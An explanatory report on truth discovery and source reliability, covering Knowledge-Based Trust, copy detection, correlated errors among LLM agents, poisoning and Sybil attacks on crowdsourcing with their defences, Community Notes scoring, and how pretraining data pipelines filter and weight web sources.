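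Google's public guide to its ranking systems still lists PageRank and includes no score based on a site's facts. The guide covers only the more notable systems, so the omission doesn't rule one out.

Google has reason to be careful with any such score because websites could manipulate it. After Google's founders published the PageRank method, spammers began paying one another for links. If KBT affected rankings, a dishonest site could raise its score by publishing thousands of true but trivial facts alongside a few profitable lies.

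### From extractors to language models

Rating sources and extractors together also became part of the literature on building knowledge bases. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of that field, describes it as a way to weight the output of different extractors, and notes that page layout gave the best results, while web tables and search query logs gave poor ones. By 2023, the lead researcher on KBT was working on combining knowledge bases with language models, which *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* (Dong, 2023) calls "dual neural" knowledge graphs.

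A language model could also replace the extractors. It can find claims without separate training for each predicate, so it could cover many pages and topics that Google's extractors missed. But a model that has learned that Obama is American might return "USA" for page 6, which states Kenya. Extractor 4 made the same mistake, though a language model could make it systematically, replacing false claims with true ones wherever it had learned the answer. Unreliable websites would then look more accurate than they are.

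Running the same model five times wouldn't give five independent extractors either, because the runs would tend to share this error. One safeguard would be to have the model quote the passage that states each claim, and have a separate program check that the passage is on the page.

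## What happens when sources copy or collude?

Truth discovery treats agreement between sources as evidence, but sources also agree when they copy one another. In the six-item example, C, D and E made most of their mistakes on different items. Suppose instead that all three publish the same answer sheet, with yes for items 1 to 3 and no for items 4 to 6. The true answer to every item is still yes.

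| Source | Items 1–3 | Items 4–6 | Matches with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 3 of 6 |
| B | yes | yes | 3 of 6 |
| C | yes | no | 6 of 6 |
| D | yes | no | 6 of 6 |
| E | yes | no | 6 of 6 |

C, D and E are each right half the time, as before, but the majority is now wrong on three items instead of one. After smoothing with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, C, D and E each have a weight of 1.95, while A and B each have a weight of zero. On items 4 to 6, the program calculates odds of 343 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and further rounds never change those odds.

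Counting the three copies as one vote recovers the correct answers. "Yes" wins items 4 to 6 by two votes to one, so A and B score 6/6 and the shared sheet scores 3/6.

Knowing which sources to merge is difficult. A and B also give identical answers, because both are always right. If the program merged every set of identical sources, it would have one vote on each side of items 4 to 6.

### How shared errors reveal copying

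Reliable, independent sources agree on many true values, but they rarely give the same false value when many false values are possible. Dong and colleagues used this difference to detect copying in their work on ACCU.

Suppose two sources both have reliability A, each item has n false values, and a copier copies any given value with probability c and otherwise finds its own. The probabilities for one item are:

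same true value, if independent: A²

same true value, if one copies: cA + (1 − c)A²

same false value, if independent: (1 − A)²/n

same false value, if one copies: c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n

If the two values differ, the copier can't have copied that item, so copying multiplies the probability of a difference by 1 − c, where c is the copying rate. The table gives the results for a reliability of 0.8, ten false values and a copying rate of 80%.

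| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| the same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

One shared false value is as much evidence of copying as about twenty shared true ones. Suppose two websites cover the same ten items, and the probability that one copies from the other starts at 0.2. If they share eight true values and differ on the other two items, the probability falls to 0.04. If they instead share false values for those two items, it rises above 0.999.

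The program then reduces the copier's vote without removing it, because a copier may have found some values itself. If p is the probability of copying and c is the share of a copier's values that are copied, the vote counts for 1 − cp. Suppose three sources give the same value, c is 0.8, and p is 0.4 for each pair. The first source counts for 1, the second for 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the third, which may have copied from either of the others, for 0.68² = 0.46. Together they count for 2.14 votes instead of 3.

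A program can use shared errors to detect copying only if it has identified the false values. But *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that identifying them requires working out which sources are dependent. Dong and colleagues therefore added copy detection to the loop, so that each round re-estimates the copying, the reliabilities and the true values.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copy from the third and add a few errors, so a majority vote gets three researchers' employers wrong. The program first counts the values each pair of sources shares, regardless of whether they are true. This gives the third, fourth and fifth sources a 0.99 probability of dependence on one another, but it also gives the first two sources a probability of 0.87, because they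 share three values.

The values shared by the first two sources win the first discounted vote, so the probability that these sources are dependent falls to 0.18. The copies share losing values, so their probability of dependence stays high. The program is now right about four of the researchers. When it also weights the sources by reliability, it gets the fifth right in the fourth round, and the first source's estimated reliability eventually reaches 0.97.

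Dong and colleagues also tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the lists for 100 books against the books' covers. They counted a list as right only if it was complete and in the right order.

| Method | Share of books right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.71 |
| Reliability weights only | 0.79 |
| Copy detection only | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.87 |
| Both, with support from similar lists | 0.89 |

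Copy detection alone helped more than reliability weights alone. The most-copied bookshops weren't especially accurate. Ten shops each seemed to have more than ten copiers, and a vote among those ten got only 58% of the books right.

Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying when a falsehood is popular. If everyone who is wrong about an item gives the same wrong answer, n is effectively 1, and a shared error is only about four times as likely with copying as without it. Li and colleagues note that the method also has little evidence of copying when sources copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. Missing this copying does little harm on most items, but when the good source is wrong, its copiers repeat the error.

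### When the copies are the majority

The method can also penalize the wrong sources. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the program takes the majority's answers as true and then looks for shared errors. A and B are honest, but they seem to share three errors, so the estimated probability that one copied from the other is 0.97. C, D and E seem to share six true answers, and the probability for each pair of them is only 0.43. The program therefore cuts A's and B's votes more than the copies' votes.

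Dong and colleagues start from agreement alone, which avoids this mistake in the first round, but the program still gets items 4 to 6 wrong. Every pair with identical answers gets a probability of 0.63, and "no" wins those items by 1.74 votes to 1.50. From then on, the program treats the wrong answers as true.

This problem is especially relevant to language models because many AI agents are the same model with different instructions or tools. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 agents built from five base models, all small enough to run locally. The agents differed widely on 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

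| Base model | Agents | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 0.43–0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Mistral, Phi 3.5 and Gemma 2 | 1 each | 0.61–0.63 |

The Llama agents were the largest and weakest group, and they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote was right on 62.4% of questions. Dawid and Skene's method was right on only 50.0%, because it rated the Llama agents as the most reliable. Its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. The same program beat the majority vote on simulated agents that erred independently, so the dependence between the agents' errors caused its poor result.

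Berti-Equille's method gives each agent a weight of one divided by the number of agents with the same base model. The six Llama agents get 1/6 of a vote each, the four Qwen agents get 1/4 each, and the other three agents get a full vote each. If all the Llama agents choose one answer, and the Qwen agents and Mistral choose another, the Llama answer wins a headcount by six to five but loses the weighted vote by two to one.

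This raised accuracy from 0.624 to 0.716 without an answer key. On 10,000 MMLU questions the gain was smaller, from 0.674 to 0.707, or about 320 more correct answers. Almost all of the gain came from the weights, since a single weighted vote did as well as the full loop. The loop was mainly useful for estimating the agents' reliabilities. It ranked them in nearly the right order, whereas Dawid and Skene's method ranked them roughly in reverse.

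If nobody knows which base model each agent uses, the program can group agents by how often they agree, whether or not their answers are right. On the MMLU sample, these groups matched the base models exactly. Berti-Equille compared grouping by base model and grouping by agreement with shared-error detection, using questions from ARC, a school science test, and adding simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Once these agents were the majority, accuracy was about 0.86 with grouping by base model, 0.72 with grouping by agreement, and 0.46 with shared-error detection. Shared-error detection did worst because the program had accepted the simulated agents' answers as true and so found no errors to penalise.

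Different base models may not be fully independent either. Berti-Equille cites a 2025 paper by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, who found correlated errors even between models with different architectures, particularly when the models were more capable or came from the same provider. A record of base models would not show these links.

### When discounting makes things worse

Similar agents may agree because they are right, in which case discounting their votes discards good evidence. To measure how often this happens, Berti-Equille formed 713 smaller pools of agents and tested each on four benchmarks, for 2,852 cases in total.

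On MMLU, when the largest group was not the most accurate, discounting by base model beat the majority vote in 98% of randomly chosen pools, with a median gain of 10 percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting did worse than the majority vote in 84% of pools, with a median loss of 3 points. The pattern was the same on ARC. But on TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers, discounting did worse in most pools of both kinds. On SciQ, where nearly every agent was right, discounting made little difference.

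In another test, Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full pool. On MMLU, this raised the majority vote's score to 0.808, while the discounted vote's score stayed at about 0.71.

An operator would therefore like to know in advance whether the largest group is weak or strong. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that need no answer key, including how often the largest group's most common answer matches the other agents' most common answer. With all four benchmarks combined, neither statistic predicted much better than chance whether discounting would help.

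A few trusted labels, meaning independently checked answers, are much more useful. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions and following it on the rest gave an accuracy of 0.805 on MMLU, compared with 0.711 for the discounted vote. This approach beat every method of combining the agents' answers on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA.

The effect of the labels depends on how the program uses them. When Berti-Equille instead fixed up to 20% of the answers inside the loop, accuracy on the other questions changed by at most 2 percentage points. The example with copied answers shows why. If someone checks item 4 and fixes its answer as yes, the copies still match the program's answer key on five of the six items. A and B match it on only four, so items 5 and 6 stay wrong. But a reader who scores the sources on item 4 alone will follow A or B and get all six items right.

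Twenty labels were enough here because the agents differed so much. For a source of reliability 0.8, a score from 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to tell a Qwen agent from a Llama agent but too large to rank two good sources. Following a single source also works only if that source answers every question. Few websites do, so web data usually requires combining sources.

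### Earning trust and then lying

Besides copying carelessly, a source can lie deliberately. Truth discovery gives such a source a reason to be accurate most of the time, because accuracy increases the weight given to its lies. A source that is right 99% of the time has a log-odds weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, while one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the first source lies about one item, it can therefore outvote eleven sources of the second kind, whose combined weight is 4.5.

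Reliability weights are right on average if errors are random. But an attacker chooses which claims to falsify, so a source's accuracy on other claims is little evidence that it is right about the one the attacker cares about. The attacker can easily build a good record by copying facts from an encyclopedia.

Limiting the weights reduces the damage. If the program treats no source as more than 90% reliable, the liar's weight falls to 2.2, enough to outvote only five sources that are 60% reliable. But an honest source that is right 99% of the time loses just as much influence.

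Trusted labels are less useful here than they were for weak groups. If someone checks 20 of the source's 100 answers at random, the sample will miss the lie four times in five, and the source will get a perfect score. Checking items that someone would profit from falsifying, such as drug doses, gives a better chance of finding the lie, but those answers usually take more work to verify. The operator also has to keep the list of checked items secret, or the attacker can answer those honestly and lie elsewhere.

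Dong and colleagues measured how many colluding sources it takes to change one true value. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added a group of falsifiers that all gave the same false value for the target item. On other items, one falsifier answered independently and the rest copied it at a set rate, choosing a random value when they didn't copy.

| Leading falsifier's errors on other items | Share copied by the others | Falsifiers needed |
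|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | more than 1,000 |
| none | 100% | more than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | about 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 |
| none | 80% | 4 |

Exact copies are easy to detect, so even a thousand of them failed. But four falsifiers succeeded when the leader had a perfect record on other items and the others copied only 80% of its answers. This kind of group needed more than 700 falsifiers to change five values. Falsifiers that copied only half their answers did better at changing many values, and 100 or fewer were enough to change 50. Copy detection therefore makes crude attacks harder but does little against a small group that varies its answers.

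### Attacks on crowdsourced labels

Most measurements of such attacks on real data come from crowdsourcing, in which many paid workers label the same items and a program combines their answers. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked Dawid and Skene's method on three existing sets of yes/no labels. To find out how bad an attack could be, they assumed the attacker knew the method and every honest label.

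The simplest attack is to contradict the honest workers on every item. This has little effect, because the program that estimates reliability gives such workers very low scores. Miao and colleagues instead used a separate program to choose the hostile labels, aiming to change as many final answers as possible while keeping the hostile workers' reliability scores high. Those workers agreed with the honest ones on items whose answers they couldn't change, which gave them more influence on items where the vote was close.

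| Task | Honest labels per item | Answers changed when 27% of workers were hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 8 | nearly 50% |
| Are these two products the same? | 3 | no more than about 30% |
| Is this tweet positive about a company? | 20 | no more than about 2% |

On the smile data, two hostile workers changed more than 10% of the 2,134 answers, though each gave only 250 labels, fewer than the average honest worker. The hostile workers also received high reliability scores. The percentage counts every answer that differed after the attack, so some of the changes may have corrected mistakes.

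The tweets were probably the hardest to attack because each had 20 honest labels. Collecting that many labels is a defence, but it costs more than twice as much per item as collecting eight. The number of labels can't be the only factor, though, because the product data had the fewest labels per item and was harder to attack than the smile data.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested similar attacks on numeric answers. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers added four hostile workers and targeted 60 texts. Each targeted text had one hostile rating and ten honest ones. Under CRH, which weights sources by their distance from the estimated truth, the average squared error rose to 93.69. The square root of that is 9.7, so a typical shift was about ten points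 on the 200-point scale.

Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The milder one sorts the ratings for each text, splits them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group and then uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings fall in the first or last group, so they usually don't affect the median. This method needs no knowledge of the attack, but it weakens as hostile workers' ratings fill more of the groups. On temperature forecasts with 30% hostile workers, it left a typical error of almost four degrees.

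The defence that worked better in the tests removes the workers whose absence would change the answers most. However, it assumes the operator knows an attack is under way and how many workers are hostile. It could also remove an honest expert, because the absence of someone who is right when most others are wrong would change the answers too.

Keeping the method secret offers limited protection. Miao and colleagues' attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the items. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* presents an attack on methods that the attacker doesn't know. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, likens secrecy-based reputation systems to cryptography before it had formal proofs of security. He proposes a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

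### Fake identities

One attacker on the open web can increase their share of the sources by registering hundreds of websites or accounts, as some propaganda campaigns have done. Researchers call these apparently separate sources Sybil identities.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that symmetric reputation systems, a large class, can't rule out such attacks. Traupman defines a system as symmetric if relabelling the participants doesn't change their reputations. Such a system calculates reputations only from who rated or linked to whom, and gives no participant special status at the start.

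Suppose an attacker creates a fake twin for every honest participant and has the twins rate one another exactly as the honest participants do. If everyone swapped names with their twin, the network would look the same. A symmetric reputation system, which scores participants only by the pattern of ratings, must therefore give each participant and their twin the same score, so the most trusted honest participant has an equally trusted fake twin.

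The same argument applies to truth discovery programs that start by treating all sources alike. To change one answer, an attacker creates a twin of every honest source. Each twin copies its original on every item except the target, where it gives the attacker's false value if the original gives the true one, and vice versa. The claims for the two values are then balanced, so the program can only declare a tie, which one more fake source would break. Copy detection could show that each source has a near-copy, but not which of the two is the original.

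The attacker needs only about as many fakes as there are honest sources covering the target item, since only those sources need twins with opposing claims. That number can be very small because many items have only one claim, as most of the city populations do in Waguih and Berti-Équille's data. This kind of collusion also threatens peer prediction, which scores sources by how informatively their claims agree.

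One defence is to make identities harder to create. Traupman mentions systems that require a new user to perform a large computation or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated sign-ups. If each identity costs $10, a thousand cost $10,000. That would deter a prankster but not a company that expects to earn millions from a false claim. Honest newcomers would have to pay too, and they may have less money than the attacker.

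Provenance records, which show where and when each claim appeared, can distinguish originals from copies. If one site published a value a year before another, the later site can't be the earlier one's source. But the dates must be ones that an attacker can't forge, such as those in an independent web archive. Provenance also doesn't show whether the earliest claim is true.

### Spreading trust from known sources

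Another way to break the symmetry is to choose a few sources that people have checked, called seeds, and let trust spread from them. Seeds pass trust to the sources they endorse, which pass some of it on. Fake sites that endorse one another receive no trust unless a source connected to the seeds endorses one of them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman also identified conditions under which asymmetric systems of this kind resist Sybil attacks. EigenTrust, a well-known method for file-sharing networks, likewise relies on participants that its operators trust in advance.

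The details of how trust spreads matter a great deal. PageRank scores participants by how often a random walk along the links between them visits each one. Stannat and colleagues describe an attack on a version in which the walk starts from a chosen participant. An attacker adds one fake identity and links it strongly to the real one in both directions. A walk that reaches either identity then tends to go back and forth between them, which raises both scores.

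Maximum flow is harder to exploit. It treats trust like water running from the seed through pipes, with each endorsement as a pipe of limited width. If the attacker's main site can receive at most 10 units, no fake site behind it can receive more than 10. But if the program calculates each score separately, a hundred fake sites can each receive the same 10 units. Stannat and colleagues point out that the total can therefore grow without limit. This is a serious weakness in a vote, which depends on the total. To prevent it, the program would have to calculate the flow to all the sites together, so that the hundred sites shared 10 units.

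Whoever chooses the seeds has a large influence on which claims are accepted, and an attacker who takes over a seed, or gets one to endorse a fake site, gains the trust that comes with it. New and obscure sources start with little or no trust even if they are accurate, which could exclude many of the accurate but little-linked sites that Knowledge-Based Trust found.

Endorsements also have to reflect a judgement that the source is accurate. A newspaper may link to a site because the site is accurate or entertaining, or because the article is criticising it. Choosing seeds by checking their facts doesn't solve this, since an accurate source can be careless about what it links to.

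### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, limits the influence of one-sided groups in another way. Users write notes on posts that may be misleading, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if enough people who have usually disagreed with each other in past ratings find it helpful.

The core of the scoring algorithm is a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

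rating = constant + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The program learns all of these quantities from the ratings. Nobody labels the raters by their politics, but the program gives similar leanings to raters who tend to like the same notes. Support that these leanings can explain doesn't add to the note's helpfulness term, which is the main factor in whether the note is shown.

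Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller find one note helpful, it gets 74 votes. If 60% of each group find another note helpful, it gets 60, so a simple count ranks the first note higher. In a simplified version of the model, a note's helpfulness term is the support expected from a rater halfway between the two groups. That is 50% for the first note and 60% for the second, so the second ranks higher. Adding a thousand raters from the larger group wouldn't change this if they voted like the rest of that group.

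A truth discovery program could give more weight to a claim when sources that usually disagree both support it. One example is the height of Everest that China and Nepal agreed on, since China had earlier given a different figure. Agreement between two language models trained by different companies on different data would also count for more than agreement between two versions of one model.

This protection fails if an attacker joins both sides. Some fake accounts can rate notes like one group and some like the other until the program places them on opposite sides. Then they can all support the same false note. This is the same strategy of earning trust before lying, but it takes more accounts and time.

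The main drawback of requiring opposed groups to agree is that either group can block a well-supported fact by rejecting it. For many data items, such as birthplaces and flight times, there are also no opposed groups to compare. If both groups share a misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, their agreement will make the error look better supported.

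## Do developers judge source reliability when they choose pretraining data?

Developers put a lot of work into curation, which means choosing, filtering, weighting and labelling the documents in a training corpus. But their published methods rarely check whether a document's claims are true. A search of data reports from 2025 and 2026 found no pipeline that runs truth discovery on its pretraining text, though companies that keep their pipelines secret may do more.

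Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table lists the usual steps.

| Step | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Blocklists of websites | whether a site carries spam, adult or other unwanted content |
| Rules about the text | form, such as length, repetition and stray symbols |
| Quality classifiers | style, educational value or resemblance to chosen examples |
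| Deduplication | whether the corpus already contains the same text |
| Repeating much-copied pages | popularity |
| Extra weight for chosen sources | the developers' opinion of a source, or its effect on test scores |

### Blocklists, rules and missing sites

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes how the developers began filtering 252.6 billion web documents. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, then removed documents that were too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Rules like these catch garbled text, but they would keep a clearly written page that gives a wrong date.

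Some developers inspect websites individually. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) checked the 300 most frequent web domains in each language for unsafe or unwanted content and poor machine translation, and removed certain sources entirely. It also sorted the Russian text into 200 topic clusters and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics, which excludes accurate articles as well as inaccurate ones.

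Website owners also influence what a corpus contains. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages not to collect. The crawler that collected academic papers for *Olmo 3* obeys these files and doesn't bypass paywalls. If careful publishers exclude crawlers more often than other sites do, the remaining text becomes less reliable on average. Suppose carefully edited sites supply 20% of the available text, then withdraw 30% of their pages, while all other sites withdraw 5% of theirs. The careful sites' share falls to 14/(14 + 76), or about 16%. Later filtering can't recover the missing pages.

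### What quality classifiers learn

A quality classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples to score documents, so its scores depend on the labels. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and simple explanations written for a question-and-answer forum. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text, which contains both true and false pages. The score therefore mostly measures how much a page resembles a helpful answer.

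FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, scores web pages on educational value, not source reliability. It was trained to imitate the grades, from 0 to 5, that a much larger language model gave to web pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the scores also depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers' scores rose by about 0.4.

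Of the pages that had originally scored 2 or less, 5% to 7% scored at least 3 after rewriting, depending on which of the three classifiers scored them. A score of 3 is a common threshold for keeping a page. Some rewritten pages may have been clearer and more useful for learning, but a false claim that survived the rewriting had a better chance of entering the corpus. The labels caused part of the problem. When people graded 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, their grades averaged 0.77 points below the language model's.

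The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, measures how much a classifier can help. The developers had a language model follow a handwritten prompt to label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels. They then trained models on English web text, giving more weight to pages that a classifier ranked highly. If they had used a popular open classifier from the DCLM project instead of their own, they would have needed 1.35 times as much computation to reach the same error in predicting unseen web text.

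That is a large saving, but the test doesn't measure accuracy. A model that has learned a common myth will be better at predicting the many web pages that repeat it.

Other pipelines use similar signals. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, uses a language model to label documents for educational quality and toxicity. *PLLuM* (2025), on Polish models, uses a classifier based on statistics about characters, words and sentences. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) combines measures such as length, repetition, predictability and safety. Pages that do well on these measures may be more accurate on average, but none of the measures tests accuracy directly.

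### Deduplication and popularity

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, cut the web collection for *Olmo 3* from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The process first removed exact copies, then near-copies, and finally long passages that appeared in many documents. It kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies.

Removing duplicate text from the training data limits the influence of copied claims. If 500 websites publish the same press release word for word, the model trains on it about once. But if 500 journalists each rewrite the press release, their articles can all stay in the data, because the program that removes duplicates compares wording and not where the claims came from.

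Deduplication also discards evidence about how many sites support a claim. If two sites independently compile the same table of flight times, the program may delete one as a duplicate. After deduplication, a report that 50 newspapers each checked before printing looks the same as one that 50 spam sites copied. *Olmo 3* acknowledges part of this loss, citing evidence that pages with more duplicates tend to be slightly better and noting that its method discards this signal.

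*K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed. It gave each web document a weight based on its number of duplicates: 3 for a handful, 5 for up to 100, 8 for up to 1,000, and 10 for more. The paper calls duplication only an indirect sign of quality.

The number of near-duplicates is an even weaker sign of independent support. The developers found that small groups of near-duplicates were often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. Groups of 1,000 or more usually contained standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Documents from those largest groups made up only about 0.01% of the final mixture, so their high weight probably did little harm.

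Developers also have to choose which copy of a duplicated document to keep. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, when identical code files appear in several repositories, the program gives priority to the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which measure popularity. For other near-duplicates, it uses a ranking of sources and the documents' quality scores.

### Extra weight for encyclopedias and other sources

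Developers can also train on some sources more often than others. Wikipedia supplies about 0.9% of the training mixture for *K2-V2*, and a version with summaries of linked articles supplies another 0.9%. In the main training stage of *Olmo 3*, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04%, less than one full pass through the available text. The same mixture repeats educational code about three times and mathematical web pages more than four times. The Olmo 3 developers say they prefer to save small, valuable sources for a later stage.

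The *Olmo 3* developers set the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would give the best results on a set of tests. A source therefore gets a larger share if it improves the test results. The tests may reward accurate knowledge of science, but they don't measure, for example, the accuracy of local news.

### The closest existing methods

*JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline that comes closest to labelling source reliability. The researchers built a 35-billion-parameter model at China Mobile and added context to documents in a training stage of 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The context included the date, author and publishing website, with notes on the site's popularity and authority. They hoped the model would learn, for example, to treat claims in preprints more cautiously than those in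 good journals.

These labels describe a source's standing, which may differ from its record of correct claims. The model scored 1.79% higher than a Qwen model of similar size on tests of safety and trustworthiness, but the two models differed in many other ways. In a closer comparison, Feng and colleagues replaced the labelled documents with unlabelled ones, and the model's prediction error during training was higher. This shows that the labels helped the model predict text, but not that it learned which claims to believe.

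Developers do check correctness directly when they create exercises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes comparing generated problems with published answers and running code to see whether it worked. When a programming problem had solutions but no tests, the developers built tests from cases on which several solutions agreed. This resembles a vote among sources, but for problems whose answers a program can check. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removes individual claims judged incorrect from documents and merges the rest into a new training set, but for fine-tuning, a later stage that uses far less text than pretraining.

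### Training with source labels

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents preceded by a label of their origin. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line giving its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model learns to predict the document's words but not the label. The last 10% omits the labels so that the model also works without them.

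This final phase is necessary. A model trained only on labelled documents scored 28.8% on a school science test when used without labels, compared with 42.7% for a model trained normally.

Gao and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and found that MeCo improved results at every size. In the main experiment, a 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo. Each result comes from a single training run, and MeCo did worse on three of the ten tests.

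The labels also made it possible to steer the finished model by adding a web address to a question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
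| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Changing the web address at the start of the prompt from a forum's to a trivia site's raised the model's CommonsenseQA score by 7.3 points. In a separate test, starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic.

An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved answers to common-knowledge questions, so better answers alone don't show that the model had learned which sites are reliable. The words in the address must have had an effect, perhaps by suggesting a quiz, because the model can't have learned the record of a site that doesn't exist. When Gao and colleagues replaced web addresses with meaningless codes during training, they found that the labels mainly helped by grouping documents from the same source. That grouping could help a model learn that one site is more careful than another,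 but these experiments didn't test whether the model favours the more careful site when two sites disagree.

### When source labels hurt

Labels can also reduce what a model learns from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, which came from five choices, each between two sets of rules. A label could reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the runs with labels, half of the training sentences had one.

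The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of sentences without labels and measured how often they completed them grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol beginning | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given the first five symbols, the models trained on detailed labels almost always failed. Tests found that their internal activity didn't indicate which grammar the symbols came from, whereas that of the model trained without labels often did. Given longer beginnings, the models trained on labels did about as well as the one trained without labels, or slightly better.

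A model trained with reliability labels might have the same weakness. It could rely on the label to recognise careless writing and never learn the signs of carelessness in the text. A short question from a user would then give it little usable information. MeCo may reduce this risk by ending training with an unlabelled phase, whereas Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled sentences throughout training. Their models were small and learned only artificial grammars, so the size of the effect in ordinary language models is uncertain.

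### What a Knowledge-Based Trust pass would need

A developer could adapt Google's Knowledge-Based Trust method to score the sources in a training corpus by their accuracy. Suppose the corpus contains a 2016 travel blog that gives Everest's height as 8,848 metres.

A program first has to extract each claim and the passage that states it. It also has to recognise whether the page asserts the claim or quotes it to reject it. Otherwise, the program will penalise fact-checkers for the myths they correct. The web portion of the *Olmo 3* mixture has 3.15 billion documents. At ten claims per document, that would be about 32 billion claims, eleven times the number of triples in Google's main test.

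A model with 1 billion parameters could read all 5.9 trillion tokens of the mixture using about 1% of the computation needed to train the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, since training takes about three times as much computation per parameter and token as reading does. Writing out the claims would take more computation, and so would using a larger model to reduce extraction errors.

Next, the program has to match claims about the same data item. It must keep the height of Everest's snow cap separate from the height of the rock, and recognise different names for the mountain. Many claims will have no match in the corpus, so they add no evidence about their website's reliability.

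The program also needs dates. The blog agreed with the usual figure in 2016, so the new measurement from 2020 shouldn't count against it. A crawl date isn't enough, because a crawler may collect a page years after someone wrote it. Deduplication makes this harder if it keeps only the latest copy. For each group of duplicates, the developer should record every site that carried the text and the earliest known date, so that the program can tell copies from separate reports before it counts support.

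Scores should vary by topic, and the *Olmo 3* pipeline already sorts web pages into 24 topics. If a site has few checkable claims on a topic, the program can use the site's overall score instead. People would also need to check a random sample of claims, including some from low-scoring sites, to test the scores.

Finally, the developer has to connect the scores to the training text, which is feasible with existing tools. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model's training files record which document each stretch of text came from.

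### Delete, down-weight or label?

Deleting a whole source is simple but wasteful. If a website is right about 80% of its claims, deleting it removes four true claims for every false one. Deleting only the claims that a program judges false keeps more information, but the program can mistakenly remove correct minority views.

Down-weighting a document makes the model train on it less often. Suppose 90 pages repeat a myth and 10 correct it. If the developer samples the 90 pages at a tenth of the normal rate and uses each of the 10 corrections three times, the model trains on the myth 9 times and the correction 30 times. But it also trains less often on everything else in those 90 pages, and nothing in their text identifies the myth as false.

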